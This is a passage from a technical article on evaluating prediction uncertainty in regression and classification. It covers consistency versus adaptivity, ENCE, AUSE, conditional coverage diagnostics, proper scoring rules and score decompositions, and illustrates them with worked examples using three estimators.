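|---|---|---|---|
| B, exaggerated | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| A | 0 | 0 | infinite |

B is correct for every case, but the exaggerated version of B gets a better LENCE because its higher $C_v$ outweighs its calibration error. C also gets a better LENCE than A, although A gives better results when a user combines measurements. If the noise were constant, A would be the correct estimator, but its LENCE would still be infinite.

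Reporting the two numbers separately is safer. A $C_v$ near zero then means that the estimates are almost constant, which is a reason to check whether the errors vary with the input. A high $C_v$ rules out constant estimates, but it is not evidence that the uncertainty is informative, because the $C_v$ of C is as high as that of B.

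## How can one test whether uncertainty rises where errors are larger?

A test has to compare stated uncertainties with actual errors to distinguish estimator B, whose uncertainties are correct, from estimator C, which chooses them by coin toss. It has to compare them over groups of cases, because a single error is weak evidence. Even when an uncertainty of 3 is correct, the error is often near zero.

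The result depends on how the tester forms the groups. Pernot's distinction between consistency and adaptivity describes the two main choices. In terms of the z-score, the error divided by its stated uncertainty, the conditions are

$$\text{consistency:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[z^2 \,\big|\, \sigma(x) = \sigma\big] = 1 \quad \text{for every } \sigma$$

$$\text{adaptivity:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[z^2 \,\big|\, x\big] = 1 \quad \text{for every input } x$$

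One can check consistency by grouping cases with similar stated uncertainties, and adaptivity by grouping cases with similar inputs. Estimator A's stated uncertainty is 2.24 for every input. It is consistent because its mean squared z-score is 1 overall, but it is not adaptive because that score is 0.2 on easy inputs and 1.8 on hard ones.

### Grouping by uncertainty and grouping by input

The ENCE normally measures consistency, because it sorts cases by $\sigma$. C states 1 for half of the cases and 3 for the other half, but its actual error is 2.24 in both halves:

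$$\text{ENCE}_C = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|1 - 2.24|}{1} + \frac{|3 - 2.24|}{3}\right) \approx 0.75$$

A's ENCE is zero, apart from chance variation. However, Pernot points out that the formula works for any grouping. Grouping by input type raises A's ENCE to 0.45. The same grouping happened by accident when the data file listed the easy cases first.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENCE, grouped by stated uncertainty | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
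| ENCE, grouped by input type | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Mean squared z-score, easy / hard | 0.2 / 1.8 | 1 / 1 | 0.56 / 5 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals, easy / hard | over 99% / 78% | 90% / 90% | 95% / 66% |

C has the same ENCE as A when we group by input type, because the ENCE averages the variances in each group before comparing them with the errors. Each z-score divides an error by its own uncertainty, so the z-scores also reflect the hard cases where C's uncertainty is 1.

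Neither grouping is enough on its own. If we multiply all of C's uncertainties by 5/3, its overall mean squared z-score becomes 1, and its values for easy and hard inputs become 0.2 and 1.8, the same as A's. Only grouping by stated uncertainty then distinguishes C from A.

The opposite can also happen if an estimator multiplies each of B's uncertainties by either 0.82 or 1.41, chosen at random. Its mean squared z-score is 1 for both input types, but 1.5 for predictions given the smaller factor and 0.5 for those given the larger one.

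If a model's uncertainty is a fixed function of the input, perfect adaptivity implies consistency. But a tester can check adaptivity for only a few features of the input, so both properties are still worth checking.

### Local z-scores and local coverage

Pernot (2022), in *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry*, turned these ideas into a procedure called local z-score variance analysis:

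1. Choose a variable, such as the stated uncertainty, the predicted value or a feature of the input.
2. Sort the cases by that variable and divide them into groups.
3. Compute the variance of the z-scores in each group.
4. Estimate a 95% confidence interval for each variance by bootstrapping, which means recomputing it on many random resamples of the group.
5. Look for intervals that don't contain 1, and for trends across neighbouring groups.

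Later versions use the mean squared z-score instead of the variance, so they also count errors that are systematically too high or too low. A's value of 0.2 on easy cases means its uncertainties there are too large by a factor of $1/\sqrt{0.2} = 2.24$, and its value of 1.8 on hard cases means they are too small by a factor of $\sqrt{1.8} = 1.34$.

Pernot applied this analysis to the QM9 energy predictions, using 100 groups. For a well-calibrated model, about 95% of the confidence intervals should contain 1. The share was 86% when Pernot grouped the molecules by stated uncertainty, but only 60% when he grouped them by mass and 62% by their fraction of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen. Checking only consistency, by grouping on stated uncertainty, would therefore have missed most of the miscalibration. For molecules lighter than 120 daltons, the stated uncertainties were too large by a factor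 of about 1.4.

The same procedure works for intervals if we replace the variance of the z-scores with coverage. Pernot used this version to check published 95% intervals for the vibrational energies of 99 molecules. Overall coverage was 92%, which is compatible with 95% for such a small sample. But coverage rose from 84% among the molecules with the smallest stated uncertainties to 100% among those with the largest, so the uncertainties probably varied too much.

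The trend was much weaker when Pernot sorted the molecules by their fraction of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen, which the intervals' designers had used to set the widths. Testers should therefore include variables that were not used to build the uncertainty model.

The choice of variable matters just as much for A. If a feature identifies the input type correctly 80% of the time, A's mean squared z-scores in the two groups are 0.52 and 1.48, and the discrepancy is still easy to detect. If the feature is unrelated to difficulty, both means are 1 and A passes the test.

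For inputs such as images or molecular graphs, there may be no obvious feature to sort by. Pernot suggests sorting by the predicted value or a low-dimensional summary of the input. One can also draw many random groups and report the worst one, but a random group will rarely isolate a fault confined to one part of the data. For A, nearly every large random group is about half easy and half hard.

### Does the ranking of the uncertainties match the errors?

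Some tests rank the cases by stated uncertainty and by absolute error, without grouping them, and compare the two rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. It is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Even correct uncertainties correlate only modestly with the errors. An uncertainty gives the width of the distribution the error comes from, and the error can fall anywhere in that distribution. If we pick one easy and one hard case at random, the easy case has the larger error about 20% of the time. B's rank correlation is therefore only 0.51, even though its uncertainties could not be better.

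In a study of uncertainty estimates for chemical data, *Uncertain of uncertainties*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) drew errors from Gaussians with known standard deviations. The rank correlation between the errors and these correct uncertainties was 0.55. When they kept only a realistic range, in which the largest uncertainty was three times the smallest, the correlation fell to 0.31.

Researchers have interpreted such correlations differently. Rasmussen and colleagues cite one group that took correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 as evidence that its uncertainties were useful, and another that took a correlation of 0.52 as a reason not to rely on the ranking.

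They proposed comparing the observed correlation with a simulated one. One draws artificial errors from the stated uncertainties, computes the rank correlation, and repeats this about 1,000 times. The average is the correlation to expect if the stated uncertainties are correct. The table shows both values for the running example, including the exaggerated version of B, whose stated uncertainties are 0.5 and 3.12.

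| Measure | A | B | B, exaggerated | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | undefined | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Expected rank correlation | undefined | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| AUSE (lower is better) | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

B and its exaggerated version have the same correlation because both put the cases in the same order, but their simulated values differ. The correlation is undefined for A because all its uncertainties are equal.

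Rasmussen and colleagues tried several tests on nine models that predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat rather than water. The rank correlations between stated uncertainty and the size of the error were 0.10 to 0.14, when they should have been 0.18 to 0.21. For the model trained on 1,000 molecules, the overall calibration error was zero to two decimal places. But when the researchers grouped the test molecules by stated uncertainty and fitted a line to the actual errors, its slope was 0.55 instead of 1. On that line, doubling the stated uncertainty from 0.7 to 1.4 raises the actual error only from 0.84 to 1.22.

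They concluded that comparing errors with uncertainties within bins, as the ENCE does, is the best of the methods they tested. That conclusion fits their models because the models' uncertainties varied.

### Sparsification curves and AUSE

To summarise a sparsification curve in a number, one compares it with an "oracle" curve, which removes the cases with the largest actual errors first instead of those with the largest stated uncertainties. The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) is the area between the two curves. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, gave it a formal definition, which is equivalent to

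$$\text{AUSE} = \int_0^1 \frac{\text{MAE}_\sigma(\alpha) - \text{MAE}_{\text{oracle}}(\alpha)}{\text{MAE}}\,d\alpha$$

where $\text{MAE}_\sigma(\alpha)$ is the mean absolute error after removing the share $\alpha$ of cases with the largest uncertainties, and MAE is the mean absolute error of all cases.

B's AUSE is 0.29 even though its uncertainties are correct, because the oracle ranks predictions by their actual errors. A and C both score 0.64, because A's order is arbitrary and C's is random. AUSE therefore distinguishes A from B without using the inputs, but a score of 0.64 doesn't prove that an estimator is faulty. If the noise is constant, no estimator can do much better. In a simulation with constant noise, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues found an AUSE of 0.59 for the true distribution.

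AUSE can also give a bad model a good score. In another of their simulations, each outcome lay near one of two curves, chosen at random. An ensemble of networks predicted the average of the two curves, where outcomes hardly ever fell. But the distance to both curves was predictable, so the ensemble could predict the size of its errors and had a nearly perfect AUSE of 0.007. A model that had correctly learned both curves scored 0.58.

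Pernot recommends replacing the oracle with a reference curve simulated from the stated uncertainties, and using the root mean square error instead of the absolute error. After removing half the cases, B's reference and actual curves are both at 1. For C, the reference is at 1 but the actual error is still 2.24. For the exaggerated version of B, the reference is at 0.5 and the actual error is 1. This comparison tests whether the stated uncertainties are consistent with the errors. A constant uncertainty can pass it, as A does with both curves flat at 2.24.

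Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues advise against using rank correlation at all, partly because it was close to zero in their simulations even for correct uncertainties. In their simulation with varying noise, it was 0.03 for the true distribution. That value conflicts with the results of Rasmussen and colleagues and is probably a calculation error, since the correlation should be roughly 0.5 with that pattern of noise. The AUSE for the same data was 0.23, well below the 0.59 for constant noise, so the uncertainties clearly helped to sort the errors.

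### Different metrics often disagree

Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 regression metrics in a study first released in 2025 and published in 2026, the largest such comparison so far. They left out rank correlation because Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues had judged it unfavorably.

Wibbeke and colleagues trained an ensemble of five small networks on each of 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets. They applied four recalibration methods to the ensembles trained on the real datasets, and counted a metric as better or worse if it changed by more than 3%. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one metric improved while another got worse. A researcher could therefore make almost any recalibration look successful by reporting only a metric that improved.

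The metrics formed two main groups. Scores that evaluate the whole forecast, such as the CRPS, mostly agreed with one another and with the models' accuracy. Metrics that count outcomes within intervals or bins also tended to agree with one another. Some rankings of the real datasets were partly reversed between the groups.

To find out which metrics were right, Wibbeke and colleagues needed data with known uncertainties. They took the outcomes from the real datasets and generated artificial predictions whose errors had a known, varying standard deviation. Then they introduced four faults:

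- They multiplied all the uncertainties by 0.9.
- They multiplied the uncertainties by factors that ranged from 0.9 to 1.1.
- They multiplied all the predictions by 0.9.
- They distorted both predictions and uncertainties by factors that varied between cases.

The ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) detected these faults most reliably. The CWC is the mean interval width, with a steep penalty if coverage is below its target. Wibbeke and colleagues found it slightly more stable than the ENCE. However, they recommend the ENCE for general use because the CWC checks only one coverage level and requires the user to choose the penalty's strength. They also advise reporting several metrics.

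None of the four faults made the uncertainty constant, so the study doesn't show that either metric would detect an estimator like A. The ENCE would not detect it, and the CWC would do so only if its intervals were wider. The recalibrated version of A has narrower 68% intervals than B, so the constant estimator would get the better CWC score at that level.

### How many cases do the tests need?

If the tester knows the right groups, a constant uncertainty is easy to detect. A's 90% intervals contain 78% of the hard cases, and about 60 hard cases are enough for an 80% chance of showing that coverage is below 90%. Smaller deviations require more data. According to Pernot, distinguishing 99% coverage from 95% with the same reliability takes about 150 cases.

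Wibbeke and colleagues suggest about 100 cases per bin and at least 500 to 1,000 in total. More are needed when errors are heavy-tailed, because a few very large errors can dominate a bin's average. Pernot found that with 100 cases per bin, bootstrapped 95% confidence intervals for z-score variances have a true coverage of at least 90%, but that reaching the full 95% can take 1,000 cases when tails are heavy.

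The QM9 errors have heavy tails, and each of the 100 groups contained only about 139 molecules, so even a perfect model might have passed in only about 90% of the groups instead of 95%. The 86% for consistency is not far below that, but the 60% for molecular mass is still clearly a failure. Using 1,000 molecules per group would leave only 13 groups, which could hide faults in a narrow range of masses.

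The ENCE of a well-calibrated model rises with the number of bins, so comparing two such models from different papers is risky. Wibbeke and colleagues used 10 bins, for example, and Bench and colleagues used 15. Pernot explains that the number of bins hardly matters for a badly miscalibrated model, because the differences between stated and actual errors are much larger than the chance variation within bins. Model C's ENCE is about 0.75 with either 10 or 50 bins.

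A simulation can again provide a reference value. Pernot (2023), in *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty*, draws artificial errors from the stated uncertainties and computes the score a correct model would get with the same data and bins. For 5,000 cases grouped by input type, this reference value would be about 0.01 for A, whose actual ENCE is 0.45.

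Pernot used a similar score on the QM9 predictions, the average absolute value of $\ln \langle z^2 \rangle$ over the bins. The targets were all about 0.1, but the scores were 0.19 when Pernot grouped the molecules by uncertainty, 0.29 by mass and 0.27 by the fraction of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen. Rescaling the uncertainties separately in each uncertainty bin could improve consistency but did not notably improve adaptivity.

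### Letting a classifier find the groups

A tester who doesn't know which inputs are difficult can train a model to find them. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to predict from the input whether the outcome will fall inside its prediction interval. If 90% intervals have 90% coverage for every input, no classifier can do better on new cases than always predicting a probability of 0.9. A classifier that does better has found inputs where coverage differs from 90%.

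Their measure, the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT), is the difference in average loss:

$$\text{ERT}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\ell(0.9, c_i) - \ell(h(x_i), c_i)\Big]$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if interval $i$ contains its outcome and 0 if not, $h(x_i)$ is the classifier's prediction, and $\ell$ is a loss such as the squared error. The classifier must not train on the cases used to evaluate it, so Braun and colleagues use cross-validation.

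With squared error, the best possible classifier gives the average squared difference between the coverage for each input and 0.9. For A this is

$$\frac{(0.9998 - 0.9)^2 + (0.78 - 0.9)^2}{2} \approx 0.012$$

The value is zero for B but still 0.010 for the recalibrated version of A, even though its overall coverage is exactly 90%. A weaker classifier gives a lower value on average, so the method can underestimate a fault but does not systematically indicate one where none exists.

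Older measures tend to show faults that aren't there. The coverage gap is calculated by dividing the inputs into clusters and averaging the absolute difference between each cluster's coverage and the target. With 25 cases per cluster, chance alone would give B a gap of about 5 percentage points. Worst-slab coverage is the lowest coverage found in any slice of the input space, so on small datasets it tends to be low by chance even when the intervals are correct. ERT avoids this bias, but it can detect A's fault only if the input features contain information about difficulty and the classifier has enough data to learn it.

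### What can anyone guarantee?

Ideally, a method would guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input. Vovk proved in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, that this is impossible without assumptions about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) summarises the result as showing that any method with this guarantee must produce trivial prediction sets if the inputs vary continuously. In regression, this means intervals with infinite average width.

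In the courier example, suppose the data contain no deliveries to a certain address. The data would look the same even if parcels there took ten hours, so an interval that is guaranteed to be valid at that address must allow for ten hours, and by the same reasoning for a hundred. With continuous inputs, practically every new case has this problem, because its exact inputs don't appear in the data.

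The theorem applies only to guarantees that hold for every possible distribution of the data. A model can still have correct coverage for every input, as B does, but we can't prove this from a finite dataset.

Methods such as conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from errors on held-out data, guarantee average coverage. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) looked for useful guarantees between average coverage and coverage for each individual case. One candidate is 90% coverage in every group that contains at least 10% of cases. Using 99% intervals for every case achieves this, because only 1% of all cases then fall outside their intervals. Even if all of these belong to one such group, they make up at most 10% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no method can do much better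 than this wasteful solution.

Intervals can be much narrower if the user lists the groups in advance and each group has enough data. In the running example, setting the width separately for easy and hard inputs gives half-widths of 1.64 and 4.93, the same as B's.

Multicalibration extends this idea to overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for predicted probabilities, and required them to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection. The equivalent condition for variances is

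$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \mu(x))^2 \,\big|\, \sigma(x) = \sigma,\; x \in g\big] \approx \sigma^2 \quad \text{for every } \sigma \text{ and every listed group } g$$

This condition combines consistency with adaptivity for the listed groups. To meet it, an algorithm searches for a group and a level of stated uncertainty where the condition fails, corrects the uncertainty there, and repeats until it finds no more large violations. If the list includes the easy inputs and the hard inputs as groups, the algorithm changes A's variance from 5 to 1 for the easy inputs and to 9 for the hard ones, which turns A into B. It also turns C into B. But if every group on the list is half easy and half hard, A already meets the condition and the algorithm leaves it unchanged.

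## Can one score measure calibration and informativeness together?

Lakara and colleagues added a calibration error to a measure of spread, but the sum could rank an exaggerated estimator above a correct one. Proper scoring rules, available since the 1950s, are a better way to combine the two. They compare each forecast distribution with its outcome and need no bins or list of groups. In the running example, every strictly proper rule ranks B, the correct estimator, above both A, which states a standard deviation of 2.24 for every input, and C, which states 1 or 3 at random with equal probability.

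### Why errors can't cancel in a proper score

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome, so lower is better. Let $S(F,y)$ be the penalty for forecast $F$ when the outcome is $y$, and $S(F,G)$ its average when outcomes follow the distribution $G$. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it (with the signs reversed), a rule is proper if

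$$S(G,G) \le S(F,G) \quad \text{for all } F \text{ and } G$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $F = G$. A forecaster who knows the true distribution therefore can't expect a better score by stating a different one.

This inequality applies to each case separately. If a model is too uncertain about one case and too confident about another, the score penalizes both mistakes, so they can't cancel.

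Some plausible scores that combine accuracy and sharpness are not proper. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a model selection criterion that adds the stated variance to the squared error. A and B would both average $5 + 5 = 10$, but a model that made the same predictions with a stated variance of zero would get a better score of 5.

### The log score and the CRPS

The log score is $-\ln f(y)$, where $f$ is the predictive density. For a Gaussian forecast it is

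$$\text{LogS} = \frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The first term penalises wide distributions, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with $\sigma$. A does worse than B on easy cases (an average of 1.82 against 1.42) because its distributions are too wide, and on hard cases (2.62 against 2.52) because they are too narrow. Overall, A's average is 0.255 worse than B's.

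The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the cumulative distribution function instead of the density:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx$$

For each threshold $x$, the forecast implies a probability that the outcome is at most $x$. The squared difference between that probability and what happened (1 or 0) is the Brier score for that yes/no event, and the CRPS adds these up over all thresholds. It has the same units as the outcome, and for a single predicted number it equals the absolute error. If the predicted mean is correct and the noise has standard deviation $s$, the expected CRPS of a Gaussian forecast is

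$$\sqrt{\frac{2(\sigma^2+s^2)}{\pi}} - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

which is smallest at $\sigma = s$. The table gives both expected scores for the running example, including the recalibrated A, which uses the pooled error distribution, and the exaggerated B, which states 0.5 and 3.12.

| Estimator | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1.97 | 1.13 |
| A, recalibrated | 2.15 | 1.19 |
| A | 2.22 | 1.21 |
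| B, exaggerated | 2.37 | 1.15 |
| C | 2.86 | 1.26 |

C has the same coefficient of variation as B but scores worse than the constant A on both rules. Most of C's loss on the log score comes from hard cases where it gives 1 instead of the correct 3, which adds 2.9 to the loss on average. Giving 3 instead of 1 for an easy case adds only 0.65. Under the CRPS, either mistake adds 0.27.

The exaggerated B is worse than A on the log score but better on the CRPS. Propriety only guarantees that the true distribution ranks first. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* notes that the ranking of imperfect forecasts probably depends on the scoring rule.

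Gneiting and colleagues consider the CRPS more robust than the log score. If a model gives $\sigma = 1$ and its error is 9, the log score is 41.4 and the CRPS is 8.4, so a few such cases can dominate an average log score. Forecasters can also exploit the log score when outcomes take only certain values, such as whole numbers, by putting very tall, narrow spikes of density on those values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this caused problems in a 2005 forecasting competition.

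For prediction intervals, Gneiting and Raftery propose the interval score, where lower is better. For an interval with stated probability $1-\alpha$, the score is the width plus $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval. At the 68% level, the recalibrated A scores worse than B (6.9 against 6.1) because A's misses on hard cases are often large. Comparing only their mean widths would be misleading, since A has narrower intervals with the same coverage.

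Both scores also separate the four forecasters in the 2007 simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, whose PIT histograms were all practically flat.

| Forecaster | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 1.75 | 0.78 |

The climatological forecaster scores worst in that simulation, so proper scoring rules penalise a constant forecast. But the simulation's noise never changes, so these scores provide no evidence about whether the rules also penalise a constant spread.

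### Murphy's decomposition

For yes/no events, the Brier score is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. In 1973 Murphy split it into three parts. Suppose a share $w_k$ of the cases receives the forecast $p_k$, and the event happens in a fraction $o_k$ of them. The average score in this group is

$$o_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-o_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$$

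The first term on the right is zero if the forecast matches the observed frequency. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group. If $\bar o$ is the overall frequency, the average of these variances is

$$\sum_k w_k\,o_k(1-o_k) = \bar o(1-\bar o) - \sum_k w_k(o_k-\bar o)^2$$

because the total variance is the variance within groups plus the variance between them. Combining the two equations gives

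$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability, despite its name, is a calibration error, so zero is best. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes.

Suppose a model answers two equally large groups of questions, getting 95% right in one and 45% right in the other. A constant confidence of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is $0 - 0 + 0.70 \times 0.30 = 0.21$. If the model instead states 0.95 for the first group and 0.45 for the second, its resolution is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$ and its score falls to 0.1475. The whole difference comes from resolution, which a calibration test doesn't measure.

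If the model instead gives 0.70 for the first group and 0.20 for the second, its estimates are 25 percentage points too low in both. Its reliability term is 0.0625, which exactly offsets its resolution, so it also scores 0.21. This is the same score as the constant model's, even though recalibration would completely correct this model and can't help the constant one.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* extends the result to every strictly proper score, for outcomes with any finite number of categories. It replaces the squared differences with the score's own divergence, $d(F,G) = S(F,G) - S(G,G)$, which is how much worse the expected score is when the forecast is $F$ instead of the true distribution $G$. With the log score, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory.

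### Grouping loss

Resolution measures how much information a forecast gives about the outcomes, and grouping loss measures how much more it could have given from the same inputs. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates grouping loss with a calibrated classifier that gives a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer. Exactly 60% of them have cancer, but the group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has it and another in which only 20% do.

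Let $C$ be the frequency of the event among cases with the same forecast $p$, and $Q$ the true probability given the input. The Brier score then splits as follows:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

If the inputs show only which group a question belongs to, the constant 0.70 has a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.0625 and an irreducible loss of 0.1475. Its grouping loss equals the informed forecast's gain in resolution. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) gives both ways of splitting the part of the score that isn't calibration error. Together they imply that resolution and grouping loss always add up to the same total for a given set of inputs and outcomes.

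That total depends on what the inputs contain. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) stress in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that calibration is relative to a level of information. Suppose the 45% group contains two equally common kinds of question, with success rates of 80% and 10%. If the inputs reveal which kind each question is, even the informed forecast has a grouping loss of 0.061, and the irreducible loss falls by the same amount.

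Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also point out that ordinary recalibration can't reduce grouping loss, because it never separates cases that have the same forecast. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) avoids this by dividing the inputs into regions and recalibrating separately in each. In our example, recalibrating each group of questions separately would replace the constant 0.70 with 0.95 for one group and 0.45 for the other.

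Nobody observes $Q$, so grouping loss is difficult to measure. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound for it. They put cases with similar confidence into bins, then use half of the data to train a decision tree that divides each bin into regions with different success rates. On the other half, they measure how much the regions' success rates differ. They subtract the differences that chance would produce and those that arise because confidence varies within a bin.

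They tested 15 image classifiers on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other unusual versions of familiar objects. Most had substantial grouping loss. One, ConvNeXt, was calibrated overall after isotonic regression, but it was strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs like those in the training data. However, their bound can miss differences that the tree fails to find, so a low value doesn't prove that the confidences are right.

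### Does a better score mean better uncertainty?

Proper scores remain standard for judging uncertainty methods. For example, *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) reports both the log score and the CRPS for regression. But Kelen, Jung and Benczúr (2025) object in *Quantification vs. Reduction* that a model may get a better log score only because it has reduced its uncertainty, not because it describes that uncertainty better.

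They start with data that contain no noise, so all the uncertainty comes from the model's own error, and describing the uncertainty means estimating that error. The best possible log score is the entropy of the error distribution, and this entropy falls as the predictions improve. They argue that the theory of proper scores doesn't apply because it assumes a fixed target. This goes slightly too far, because the distribution of the outcome given the input is still fixed, so the theory holds for the forecast as a whole. But the theory doesn't show that a model with a better score has better error bars.

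In the running example, suppose a rival model has better inputs, and its errors are 25% smaller than B's on both easy and hard cases. It assigns every prediction a standard deviation of 1.68, equal to its root mean square error. Its log score is slightly better than B's, 1.94 against 1.97. Its CRPS is better by much more, 0.91 against 1.13, and would have been better than B's even with errors only 7% smaller. These scores could be a good reason to choose the rival for predicting every case. But a user who keeps only the safest half of the predictions has an error of 1 with B and 1.68 with the rival.

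Earlier papers raised the same concern. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) discusses the 2016 paper that introduced Monte Carlo dropout as a way to estimate uncertainty. Dropout's log scores were better than or comparable to those of two rival methods on all ten benchmark datasets, but its prediction errors were also smaller on nine of them, so it is unclear whether its uncertainties were better. *A Novel Regression Loss for Non-Parametric Uncertainty Optimization* (2021) shows that the log scores of two Gaussian forecasts with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ differ by $\ln(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)$ even when both are correct. For the courier's country and town parcels, with standard deviations of 7 and 1 minutes, the difference is 1.95.

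Kelen and colleagues add that uncertainty about the variance itself has almost no effect on scores. The two versions of A are consistent with this. The recalibrated one allows for the noise being either 1 or 3, which improves its log score by only 0.07.

A single score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a Brier score of 0.15 could come from a perfect forecaster of unpredictable events or a poor forecaster of predictable ones. In an example from *Random Forest Calibration* (2025), a loss of 0.38 consists of 0.005 for calibration, 0.025 for grouping and 0.35 that no model could remove. Wibbeke and colleagues note that the log score is also hard to interpret on its own. It also depends on the units, so converting the courier's predictions from minutes to seconds adds 4.1 to it.

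### Keeping the point predictions fixed

The simplest reply to Kelen and colleagues is to compare uncertainty estimates that share the same point predictions, as A, B and C do. Any difference in score must then come from the uncertainty. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, recommends comparing scores case by case. About 40 cases would then usually be enough to show that B's log score is better than A's, whereas detecting A's fault from the coverage of its 90% intervals takes thousands.

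Lindgren also simulates a case where two models make nearly the same point predictions. The standard deviation of the noise rises from 0.14 to 7.4 across the test inputs. Lindgren fitted one model with constant variance and one whose variance could change with the input to 20 observations, then tested both on 2,000 more. Their mean squared errors were similar, at 7.39 and 6.99 respectively. But on the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which for Gaussian forecasts is twice the log score minus a constant, the constant-variance model scored 4.82 and the other scored 1.51.

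The training inputs covered only the middle of the test range, where the noise was lower on average, so the constant variance was much too small for the test data. A constant equal to the mean squared error on the test data would have scored $1 + \ln 7.39 = 3.00$, so a little over half of the gap comes from the size of the constant and most of the rest from using the same variance for every input.

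Many methods change the predictions and the uncertainty together, so we can't compare the methods directly. We can instead compare each model with a constant version of itself, which keeps the model's predictions but replaces every $\sigma$ with the model's root mean square error. B's log score is 0.255 better than its constant version's, while the rival's gain is zero. Changing the units doesn't affect these gains. *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles* (2024) also normalises the log score to obtain a "relative log-likelihood".

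Another option is to ignore accuracy and look only at errors relative to the stated uncertainty. *Approaching Neural Network Uncertainty Realism* (2021) does this with the squared z-score, because the log score is lowest only when the prediction is perfect and $\sigma$ shrinks to zero. But A's mean squared z-score is exactly 1, so constant uncertainty would again pass a test based on that average.

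### Decomposing the score of the errors

The second reply is to report the parts of the score separately. For regression, an ordinary decomposition doesn't fully solve the problem, because resolution also includes information from the predicted means. The ideal forecaster in the 2007 simulation has high resolution even though its spread is constant. To isolate the spread, we can treat each error as the outcome and the model's predicted error distribution as the forecast. The uncertainty term is then the log score of the pooled error distribution, 2.15. Adding an estimator's reliability to this term and subtracting its resolution gives its score, apart from rounding.

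| Estimator | Reliability (0 is best) | Resolution (higher is better) | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.07 | 0 | 2.22 |
| A, recalibrated | 0 | 0 | 2.15 |
| B | 0 | 0.19 | 1.97 |
| B, exaggerated | 0.40 | 0.19 | 2.37 |
| C | 0.70 | 0 | 2.86 |

The exaggerated B scores worse than A, but it has all of B's resolution, and recalibration at each level of stated uncertainty would turn it into B. The same procedure would only turn C into the recalibrated A. Recalibration can remove 0.07 of A's total loss of 0.255 compared with B, and the remaining 0.19 is grouping loss.

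With real data, these parts can only be estimated, and the estimates depend on how the tester groups the forecasts. For recalibration by binning, *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* finds that the best number of bins grows roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so it doubles when there is about eight times as much data. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend using one set of data to estimate the calibrated forecasts and another to measure reliability.

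Zero resolution doesn't prove that an estimator is faulty, either, because a correct estimator also has zero resolution when the true uncertainty is the same for every input. To distinguish this case from A's, a tester has to use the inputs to estimate the grouping loss.

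## Do classifiers and language models show the same failure?

A constant confidence can pass a calibration test just as estimator A's constant standard deviation does. Suppose again that a model answers two groups of questions of equal size and gets 95% right in one and 45% right in the other. If it states 70% confidence in every answer, all the answers fall into one bin of the ECE. Average confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 70%, so the ECE is zero.

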